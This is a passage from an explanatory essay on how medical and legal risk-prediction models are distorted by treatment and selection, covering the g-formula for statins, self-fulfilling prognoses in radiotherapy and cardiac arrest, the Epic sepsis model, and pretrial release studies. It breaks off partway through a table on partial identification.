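The analyst finds the risk at each test result among people who remain untreated, then takes a weighted average of those risks. Each weight is the share of people with that test result among everyone who was untreated in the first period, including those who start treatment later.

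Suppose 100 similar people take no statin for five years and none has a heart attack. Thirty then have a high reading, with a 20% risk over the next five years if they stay untreated, and 70 have a low reading, with a 5% risk. The g-formula gives the risk if all 100 stay untreated as 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. If doctors put 20 of the 30 people with high readings on a statin, only 10 of the 80 who never take one have a high reading, so the expected rate among those 80 is 6.9%, which understates the risk of going untreated. The g-formula requires conditional ignorability and overlap at every decision, given the patient's history up to that point.

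*Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies* (Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2022) applied the g-formula to data on 6,707 HIV patients in the US veterans' health system. All had weakened immune systems and had never taken antiretroviral drugs, and 994 died within five years. The confounders included the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells. A low count prompts treatment, which raises the count.

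The researchers built a conventional model of the five-year risk of death, which had an AUC of 0.71 and good calibration on held-out patients. They then modeled how each patient's measurements and risk of death changed from month to month, and used these models to simulate the same 6,707 people under three policies: starting treatment immediately, starting it after an AIDS diagnosis or once the CD4 count fell below 350, and never starting it.

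The conventional model still ranked the simulated patients about as well, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.73, but its calibration was poor under all three policies. It predicted too many deaths when patients started treatment earlier than in the real data and too few when nobody received it. A health service that only wanted to rank these patients might not have noticed a problem, but one that used a fixed cutoff, such as NICE's 10%, would have treated too many people or too few.

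New models trained on the simulated outcomes were well calibrated under all three policies, but this is limited evidence of their accuracy because Dickerman and colleagues tested them on outcomes from the same simulation. They also ran a better check by simulating the treatment patients had actually received. The conventional model performed about as well on that simulation as on the real data, which suggests that the simulation reproduced existing care accurately. The simulation could still be wrong about a policy of no treatment if doctors had based treatment decisions on information missing from the records.

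Dickerman and colleagues recommend the g-formula as a stopgap. After a real change in treatment, the best option is to retrain the model on new data, but collecting that data for a five-year risk takes at least five years. The g-formula generally can't predict the effect of a new drug that nobody in the data has taken.

### Testing a model for a policy nobody has followed

In the invented example, a prediction of 8.8% for every man would be perfectly calibrated in an ordinary test against recorded outcomes. To test predictions of untreated risk, an analyst compares them with the weighted outcomes of untreated men. Those outcomes give a risk of 10.4%, so the 8.8% prediction is too low.

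The tests that Boyer and colleagues developed use this kind of weighting, and they work whether or not the model being tested is any good. For squared error the formula is

error without treatment = E[ 1(T = 0) / Pr(T = 0 | X) × (Y − prediction)² ]

where X must contain all the confounders, even if the prediction uses only some of them.

The same weighting works for policies that doctors have never followed as a whole. Each person's weight becomes the probability of their actual treatment under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose a hospital is considering a rule that every man with deposits gets a statin and nobody else does. No doctor followed that rule, but 300 men with deposits took a statin and 500 men with clear scans did not. Weighting the first group up to 400 and the second up to 600 gives 60 + 24 = 84 events, compared with the 88 recorded. An analyst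 can test a model against these weighted outcomes before anyone adopts the rule.

The choice of test can change which model looks better. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, the ordinary test showed an error of 2.9 for a conventional model and 5.5 for a model designed to predict untreated outcomes. The models' true errors for untreated outcomes were 3.6 and 1.0, respectively, and the weighted test estimated both accurately.

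The results on real data were less clear-cut. Boyer and colleagues took 4,149 people without heart disease from an American study and compared a conventional model with one weighted to predict risk without statins. The conventional model had a slightly lower error on the ordinary test, 0.069 against 0.072. The weighted model had a lower error on the doubly robust test, 0.087 against 0.090, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The conventional model also generally underestimated the risk without statins, which is the worry about QRISK3. However, three methods of estimating the conventional model's error gave results from 0.086 to 0.109. These methods should agree if their supporting models are correct, so at least one of those models was probably wrong.

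Xu and colleagues tested their English models differently, by calculating when each statin user would have had a heart attack or stroke without the drug. Their printed formula multiplies a term for time on statins by exp(0.75), about 2.1, which would make the event later. Removing a protective drug should make it earlier, and the correct factor is 0.75. If this is more than a misprint, the gains in accuracy they report are unreliable, though the predicted risks are unaffected. They found similar results among people who never started a statin, but selecting people that way risks immortal time bias.

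### Assumptions the records cannot confirm

Nobody can verify conditional ignorability from the data, which is the main objection to all these methods. Coston and colleagues accept this and say that experts who know how people made the past decisions must judge whether it holds. If they wrongly judge that it does, the estimate can be worse than one that ignores treatment. For example, the men's true untreated risk is 10.4%. If the scan results were missing from the records, an analyst using these methods would estimate it at 6.7%, while a model that ignored statins would give 8.8%.

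Boyer and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the answer would move if the assumption were wrong. Without the scans, the analyst still knows that 600 men went untreated and 40 of them had events. The unknown is r, the risk that the other 400 would have had without a statin, and the overall untreated risk is 4% + 0.4r. With no assumption about r, the overall risk could be anywhere from 4% to 44%. It would reach the 10% threshold if r were 15%, which is 2.25 times the rate among the untreated men. This doesn't settle the question, but a cardiologist can judge whether doctors were likely to have picked out patients at that much higher risk.

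Results from randomised trials let the analyst estimate the untreated risk without any scans. If trials show that statins cut risk by 25%, the men who took statins would have had 64 events without them instead of 48. Adding the 40 events among the other men gives 104 events per 1,000 men, or 10.4%. This method relies on a different assumption, that the trial result applies equally to these men.

Van Geloven lists freedom from confounding as an advantage of combining trial results with ordinary records, but whether the estimate is free from confounding depends on how the analyst combines them. Xu and colleagues build the 25% into the fitting of their model, which is roughly like counting each statin user as three-quarters of a person. For the invented men this gives 88/900, or 9.8%, which is better than 8.8% but still too low because the men who took statins were at higher risk to begin with.

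Researchers can also fit a model directly to trial data, if the trial is large enough and its participants are similar enough to the patients doctors see. But if participants stop taking the drug or drop out of the trial, estimating the risk under years of continuous treatment still requires the g-formula or a similar method.

The 2024 preprint by van Geloven and colleagues mentions another option, limiting a model to purposes such as planning care or offering psychological support. These uses may need only a status-quo prediction. But this limit is hard to enforce. Policymakers misread the COVID-19 model despite the warning attached to it, and the preprint also cites a review in which 64% of papers on COVID-19 prediction models recommended them for treatment decisions.

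NICE's draft guidance took a more practical approach. According to Pulse, it let doctors consider a statin for patients who scored below 10% if the patient wanted one or if the score might understate the risk. That helps only if the doctor knows why a score might be too low. A doctor who treats the QRISK3 score as the risk without a statin also assumes that the people who started statins during the follow-up would have done just as well without them. The trials have already shown this to be false.

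## Clinical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a predictive model can get better at ranking patients because its use is harming them. Hospital staff who keep checking the ranking after adopting a model may therefore be wrong to take a steady or rising score as a sign that the model is safe. The paper's main example is an imagined hospital that rations radiotherapy.

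### A radiotherapy example

A hospital has always given palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise giving it to fewer people, and the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It uses its own records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating patients who don't benefit from it instead of those who do.

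The following numbers are invented.

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Survival with radiotherapy | 40% | 60% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 20% | 60% |
| Survivors when everyone was treated | 40 | 60 |
| Survivors under the model's rule | 20 | 60 |

The preprint shows that for a model with only two possible scores, the AUC (counting ties as half) is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of the dead with the lower one. When everyone was treated, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new rule, the shares are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths, so the AUC rises to (0.75 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.71.

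Survival in the fast-growing group has halved, yet the model looks better than before. All 20 extra deaths occurred among patients the model had already ranked lower, which widened the gap between the groups.

Doctors sometimes reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook, for example when ventilators run short in a pandemic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold, they stop receiving ECMO and their survival may get worse. ECMO might later improve enough to save them, but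 the hospital would have no new cases to show this.

### When harm and a better AUC go together

Let Y = 1 mean survival and let x be the one feature the model uses, such as fast or slow growth. Write π₀(x) = 1 if the hospital treated group x under its historical policy and 0 if it did not, and πf(x) for the same thing under the rule based on the model f. That rule treats a group if f(x), its predicted chance of the outcome, is above a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues define two properties:

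- The model and its threshold are *self-fulfilling* if the AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.
- The model is *harmful* if some group has worse outcomes under the new rule than under the old one.

The first definition is looser than the everyday meaning. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived, so its ranking of patients came true but its survival estimate did not.

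The theorems assume that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the new rule treats one group but not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Exactly one group's treatment therefore changes. The change in survival for group x is

(πf(x) − π₀(x)) × (E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x])

The first bracket is the change in treatment and the second is the effect of treatment. For fast-growing tumours, their product is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20. For slow-growing tumours, the product is zero because their treatment does not change.

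A model is harmful if its rule takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a damaging one. The AUC rises if the change widens the gap between the groups. Both happen whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone withdraws a helpful treatment from the group with the lower predicted survival. The treatment doesn't have to work better in that group. If radiotherapy had added 20 points to survival for both kinds of tumour, withholding it from the fast-growing group would have caused just as many deaths and still raised the AUC.

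These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on the old records, so a high AUC before deployment offers no protection. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated results for many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. Some models were harmful and self-fulfilling even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

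What a change in AUC means depends on what the hospital did before and on whom the new rule treats:

| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with the better outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with the better outlook | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at higher risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
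| Treat patients at higher risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy hospital is in the top row of the table. The table is for checking afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital deployed it without a proper evaluation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend using it to test new models.

### Why stable calibration is a bad sign

A check of calibration would have caught the problem. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and 20% did.

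Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a hospital uses a model calibrated on historical data to decide whom to treat. The model stays calibrated only if, for every group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect the outcome. Calibration before deployment means that f(x) equals the group's old survival rate, and calibration afterwards means that it equals the new one. The two rates must then be the same, so the product in the formula above must be zero, which requires one of its brackets to be zero.

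A model that passes both checks has therefore not changed anyone's chances, so it has been useless as a guide to treatment. Passing both is not a flaw in a model that a hospital uses only to plan beds or to tell patients what to expect, because such a model should stay calibrated.

Lost calibration shows that outcomes have changed, and comparing the predicted and observed rates in each group shows whether they improved or worsened. But the usual response is to update the model. If the hospital refits its model to the new records, predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumours drops to 20%. That figure is correct for patients who receive no radiotherapy, and it seems to give the hospital an even better reason to withhold the treatment.

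### Limits of the theorems

The setup has one feature with two values. With more features, different kinds of patients can share a score, and the calibration result weakens. Suppose everyone with a predicted survival of 50% loses a treatment, and survival then rises to 60% in half of them and falls to 40% in the other half. The observed rate is still 50%, so the model stays calibrated even though its use has helped some patients and harmed others.

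The assumption that the historical policy treated all patients alike is more restrictive. Doctors in the pneumonia and statin cases treated some patients and not others, often for reasons related to their risk. A new rule can then add treatment for some members of a group and remove it for others, and readers can no longer use the table to interpret a change in AUC. The table also doesn't apply if something else changed at the same time, such as a better drug becoming available. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to later work policies that varied between patients and features with more than two values.

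Their definition of harm counts only the outcome that the model predicts. The radiotherapy hospital wanted to spare people side effects, and some patients might still choose a rule that is harmful by this definition, accepting a lower chance of surviving six months in return for feeling better. They would need to know, though, that the rule would halve that chance.

This shows that such models can exist under fairly ordinary conditions. The paper contains no patient data, so we can't tell from it how common they are.

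### Withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis

Something similar to the radiotherapy example happens in intensive care, although there the predictions come mostly from doctors rather than a machine-learning model. Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest stay unconscious because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors examine their reflexes, brain activity, scans and blood to judge whether they will recover, and may withdraw life support if the outlook is poor. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawing life support for this reason is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, and it happens to 40–80% of comatose survivors.

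Suppose 100 patients show a certain warning sign, and 10 of them would recover if treatment continued. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, everyone dies, and the sign appears to predict death perfectly. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction "transformative" if it changed the outcome, as for the 10, and "operative" if it changed only how the outcome came about, as for the 90. The records can't distinguish the two groups because nobody with the sign received continued care, which is the failure of overlap described earlier. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) are concerned with this loss of knowledge as well as with the deaths.

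The next doctor who consults those records will be more confident that the sign is fatal. *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes the same loop for head injuries, in which each withdrawal of life support raises the rate of poor outcomes, which leads to more withdrawals.

To estimate how many of these patients might have recovered, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 deaths from a registry in Pittsburgh. For each case, three or four specialists independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all did.

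That does not mean two-thirds of the patients would have recovered, because the median estimate was below 1%. With a threshold of 5% instead of 1%, at least one specialist saw a chance in 31% of cases, and all of them did in about 5%. Elmer and colleagues also included 564 deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest in the total of 1,431, because doctors might have withheld some treatments from these patients too.

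The specialists' judgment is hard to check. They gave high chances of recovery to 30 patients who had in fact recovered, but they had gained their expertise in a system where patients with a poor prognosis seldom got the chance to prove it wrong. They also knew that the patients under review had died. Without expert judgment, though, the data leave a wide range of possible recovery rates. Elmer and colleagues observed a good outcome in 26% of all 2,391 patients, and the figure would have been 86% if every one of the 1,431 could have recovered.

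Another way to estimate the missing outcomes is to look at places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn life support from these patients more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis. The researchers matched as many of them as they could to similar patients in South Korea and Italy who had stayed on life support. They counted an outcome as good if the patient could manage basic daily activities independently six months later.

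European guidelines call for at least two unfavourable signs before doctors conclude that the outlook is poor. No patient with two or more signs had a good outcome in any of the countries. Of the Korean patients in this group, 326 had stayed on life support, and the absence of good outcomes among them suggests a true rate of no more than about 1%. Some patients with two or more signs survived with severe disability, including 15% of the matched Koreans and 25% of the matched Italians.

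The results were very different when the comparison included everyone, whatever their number of signs:

| | Life support withdrawn | Life support continued |
|---|---|---|
| Matched with Korean patients | 1 of 298 had a good outcome | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Matched with Italian patients | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

Lagebrant and colleagues weighted the Korean and Italian results to reflect the trial patients' characteristics and estimated that 17–18% of the 497 would have had a good outcome if their doctors had continued treatment. Their abstract applies the 18% to patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the calculation covers all 497, including 303 who had two or more unfavourable signs. If none of those 303 would have done well, the estimate implies that nearly half of the other 194 would have (fewer than 90 patients).

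This estimate is probably too high. The matching accounted for factors such as age, how long the heart had stopped and the number of unfavourable signs, but not how long each patient had been unconscious. The trial patients were typically still in a coma on the sixth day, when their doctors withdrew treatment. Some of the Korean and Italian patients may have woken sooner, which would make them a healthier group. Doctors may also have seen something in the trial patients that isn't in their records. Conditional ignorability is no easier to confirm across countries than within one hospital.

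More recent evidence supports the two-sign rule. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, but none of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable signs at the end of the second week did. On its own, a result of zero out of 16 is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to nearly 20%, but it agrees with the Korean and Italian data.

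The timing of the tests made a difference. One patient had two unfavourable signs in the first week and none in the second, and later recovered. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first reflex test instead of the latest one from the two weeks, the test wrongly marked 18% of recovering patients as having a poor outlook, up from 3%.

The study excluded 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care. A model fitted to the 101 included patients predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. This is some evidence that doctors had not withdrawn life support from patients who would have recovered, but it assumes that the same test results indicate the same prognosis in both groups, as Goetze and colleagues acknowledge.

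So self-fulfilling prognoses after cardiac arrest seem to be a danger mainly for patients with one unfavourable sign or none. For head injuries, NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 500 people, which estimated that over a third could regain partial independence if care continued. This analysis was also a matched comparison, as UPMC's *Timing of recovery after severe traumatic brain injury* (2026) explains. It therefore has the same weakness if doctors withdrew care for reasons the researchers could not match on.

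Models trained on such records have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. But those patients may be unusual, since doctors and families tend to continue treatment when they see some reason for hope. Elmer and colleagues similarly warn that excluding everyone whose life support was withdrawn leaves a group that no longer represents the patients for whom doctors need a prognosis.

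### The Epic sepsis model and doctors' own orders

A model can also score well by repeating what doctors have already worked out. Epic, an American company whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, supplies a model that repeatedly estimates inpatients' risk of sepsis. Prompt antibiotics can save the lives of people with sepsis, so a warning is most useful before anyone has noticed the illness.

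Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its AUC depended heavily on which scores they counted:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before any sign that doctors had begun to treat sepsis | 0.47 |

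The signs of treatment included antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients. Before any of these appeared, the model did slightly worse than guessing.

An invented example shows how a model can reach an AUC of 0.87 without detecting anything itself. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures for the 100 patients who worry them, and 40 of those have sepsis. The model's only input is whether a doctor has ordered a culture. It gives the higher score to 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and the lower score to 890 of the 950 without it, for an AUC of (0.80 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.87. Before doctors order any cultures, the model has no information, so its AUC is 0.5.

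This model's predictions are accurate under current practice, because patients whose doctors order cultures are more likely to have sepsis. But the doctor who ordered the cultures learns nothing from the score, and if doctors waited for the score before ordering cultures, the score would stop working.

Deleting the orders from the model's inputs only partly helps. A lactate result exists because somebody ordered the test, so even its presence reveals a doctor's suspicion, much as a missing blood test in the pneumonia records suggested that a patient had looked healthy. Testing a model only on scores from before treatment, as the Michigan team did, catches this kind of leak whichever input it comes through. The cut-off may be too strict, because doctors also order fluids and cultures for patients in whom they don't suspect sepsis, so some of the discarded scores may have been real early warnings.

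An earlier evaluation at Michigan had also found a low AUC of 0.63. Epic disputed that study and then revised the model in 2022. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. It also reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2024 study used hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, so its figures apply only to the original model.

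Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the earlier Michigan evaluation for a different reason. They point out that a model that helps staff prevent an outcome can lower its own AUC, so a low AUC in a working hospital does not prove that the model is bad.

### Models that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and has treated none of them. It then adopts a model that identifies the higher-risk group and treats that group with a drug that halves the risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25. The AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' rates, now 15% and 10%, are closer together. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating". A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

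Retraining can undo the benefit even if nobody withdraws the model. A version fitted to the new records would learn that the first group has a risk of 15%. If the hospital treats people whose risk is 20% or more, it would stop treating this group, and the number of heart attacks would go back to 40. (What happens when a model goes through this cycle again and again comes up later, in the case of a lender.)

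Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, trained models to predict death or acute kidney injury using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. To simulate the effect of using the models, they altered the records as if staff had acted on the predictions and prevented some of the outcomes, and then retrained the models. They set each model to catch 90% of cases and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly did not flag. After one round of retraining, specificity fell by 9–39%.

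A model that works well can also make other models less accurate. A model for predicting death had 8–15% lower specificity when the researchers built it after the kidney model had come into use. When they introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%. A hospital might therefore look for a fault in a failing model when the cause is another model that is working well. The size of these losses depends on how often staff follow the models' advice and how well the treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both.

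Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that kept every model accurate, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model's predictions. Analysts could then use those records to try to estimate each patient's risk without the extra treatment, using the methods described for statins. But if every patient with a high score gets treated, overlap fails because there are no similar untreated patients to compare them with. The hospital would then need outside evidence, such as a trial showing that the drug halves the risk, from which it could work out that a patient with a 15% risk on the drug would have a 30% risk without it. It could also withhold the model's scores for a small random group of patients, but those patients would lose any benefit the scores bring.

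### What a trial can show

None of these accuracy measures shows whether patients do better when their doctors have the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or wards get the model. Cooper and colleagues had suggested a similar trial for their pneumonia models. Randomising doctors rather than patients keeps doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group.

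In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive in the group without the model and 40% in the group with it. Researchers could measure this difference in the trial without knowing anything about tumour growth or assuming that every confounder had been recorded. The trial would need roughly 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised doctors instead of patients, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

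A large study of another sepsis model measured patients' outcomes but didn't randomise. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed the use of TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, in five hospitals. The system monitored about 590,000 patients. The main analysis covered 6,877 people with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

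This is much closer to what a hospital needs to know than an AUC is, and a benefit of that size would be important. But staff chose which alerts to confirm quickly. They may have been slower with patients who had unusual symptoms or were on wards short of nurses, and those patients might have died more often with or without an alert. The comparison is also between fast and slow responses to the same system, so it doesn't measure how patients would have fared without it.

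Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is easier than running a trial, but other changes in care during the same months can distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, which would not have revealed the harm at the radiotherapy hospital.

Trials have limits too. No ethics committee would let researchers withdraw life support at random, so the best evidence on coma comes from comparing countries. An average benefit can also hide harm to a smaller group, unless the researchers decided in advance to look at that group and recruited enough of its members. And the result applies only to the version of the model that the doctors used. If the hospital later retrains the model on patients whom the first version helped, the researchers have not tested the new version.

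## Pretrial release and the missing outcomes of detained defendants

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait can last months, and the decision depends largely on whether the judge expects the defendant to return to court. Many courts now give judges a risk score that uses facts such as age, current charge and past record to estimate the chance of a *failure to appear*, meaning a missed court date.

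A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if that person goes free, so its records have selective labels.

### One hundred people who look the same on paper

Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge releases 60 of them, and 6 (10%) fail to appear. She detains the other 40 because of things she sees or hears in the courtroom, and 16 (40%) would have failed to appear if released. The court's data show a failure rate of 10%, but the rate would be 22% if she released all 100. A model trained on the data would estimate the next similar defendant's risk at less than half its true value.

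The judge acted on information that isn't in the file, so conditional ignorability fails. The better a judge uses such information to assess risk, the more misleading her records are. If this judge had detained 40 people for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as a bad mood, the same 10% of them would have failed after release, and the data would be right.

Pretrial release is simpler than medicine in one respect, because people in jail can't skip a hearing. The outcome under detention is therefore known, and only Y(release) is missing. But release can take several forms. As Liu and colleagues explain, a judge may set an amount of money, called bail, and defendants who can't raise it may stay in jail. Whether the court observes the outcome under release then depends on the defendant's finances as well as the judge's opinion. Defendants who pay have a financial reason to come back, so their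 failure rate may be lower than if they had been released without paying.

Some defendants are never released, so a model has no release outcomes to learn from for them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Overlap fails for such defendants, and so do the usual statistical corrections, which depend on it. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in a bad outcome for defendants whom judges consistently detain, which assumes that judges are right when they agree.

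### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm could improve on the release decisions of New York City's judges. They studied the 758,027 cases that required a release decision among all arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only this risk, so the algorithm predicted it too. Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear, so their best-known figures for crime in New York refer to missed court dates.

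They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, trained the algorithm on 443,751 of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. The algorithm adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs were age, the current charge and the criminal record, including earlier missed hearings. Among released defendants in the test data, its AUC was 0.707. The researchers point out that this figure doesn't show whether the algorithm would improve decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already decide. Even a weak algorithm would improve on releasing people at random, but even a strong one couldn't help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly.

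Some evidence against the judges doesn't depend on guessing what detained defendants would have done. The algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The researchers then simulated a policy of *re-ranking*, in which the court sorts all defendants by predicted risk and releases them in order, starting with the safest. This policy frees some people whom judges had jailed and who therefore have no recorded outcome. The researchers assumed that these people would have the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. (In the invented example, this would give the 40 detained people a risk of 10% instead of 40%.) On that assumption, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by about 42%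 with no more failures to appear. The researchers repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties across the country, this time counting new arrests as well as missed hearings. The reductions were 18.8% in failures and 24.5% in the number of people in jail.

These simulations assume that judges always follow the algorithm. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing new crimes or avoiding racial disparities. On New York's data, ranking people only by their risk of missing court would still have reduced new arrests by 11.1%. The share of racial and ethnic minorities in the jail population would have changed little, from 88.9% to 90.1%.

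### Contraction, step by step

The weak point of re-ranking is that it relies on filled-in outcomes for detained defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced *contraction*, a method that avoids them, and Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea in New York. Contraction only lets the algorithm jail more of the people whom a judge released, because the records show what those people did while free. Releasing someone whom the judge jailed would require guessing the outcome.

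Suppose two judges in the same courthouse each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear.

1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The court has an outcome for every one of them.
2. Have the algorithm rank these 90 by predicted risk and detain the top 10. That leaves 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released.
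3. Look up what the 10 did. If 7 of them failed to appear, removing them leaves 11 failures.
4. Compare the 11 failures with the strict judge's 14.

At the same release rate, the lenient judge and the algorithm together did better than the strict judge, and this comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

In New York, the researchers compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the algorithm had detained the same number of extra people, failures would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining 2.8 percentage points more defendants. Averaged over the four stricter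 groups, the algorithm would have needed about 48% as many extra detentions as the judges to reduce failures by the same amount.

The judges did worse because the extra defendants they detained came from the whole range of risk. The second group could have chosen all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third of them came from that 12%.

### What contraction assumes, and where it stops

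Contraction works only if judges differ in leniency and cases are assigned to them as if at random. Without such assignment, a strict judge might have more failures simply because she hears the cases of riskier defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues found that defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with the judge's leniency, but they could not check characteristics missing from the records.

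The comparison also assumes that lenient judges are no better than stricter ones at spotting risk in person. Lenient judges have already jailed 17.1% of defendants before the algorithm is applied, so its results would include the benefit of any risks they had spotted. To test this assumption, the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient group and used it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges were unusually perceptive, the people they released would be safer than their records suggest, and the predictions for the stricter judges would be too low. The predictions matched the outcomes closely at every level of risk.

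Contraction also can't evaluate any release rate above that of the most lenient judges. The simulated 42% cut in jailing would mean releasing 84.6% of defendants, but the most lenient group released only 82.9%, so that result must depend partly on filled-in outcomes. The 24.7% fall in failures is better supported because it keeps the release rate at 73.6%. But contraction at that rate tests a different policy, since it never releases anyone the lenient judges jailed.

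Kleinberg and colleagues calculated a worst case for re-ranking by assuming that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have detained would fail to appear if released. Under that assumption, the fall in failures to appear was roughly 14% (58% of the original estimate), and the fall in jailing was roughly 19% (44% of the original estimate). Gains remain because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore on record.

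### Using several judges to narrow the range

The worst-case calculation is an example of *partial identification*, in which analysts use the data and a few defensible assumptions to find a range for the answer instead of a single figure. The 100 defendants with identical records show how this works. Suppose a more lenient judge hears another 100 people with the same record, releases 80, and sees 12 of them fail to appear. The true rate if everyone went free is still 22%, but the estimate depends on what the analyst assumes:

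| Assumption | Estimated failure rate if everyone were released |
|---|---|
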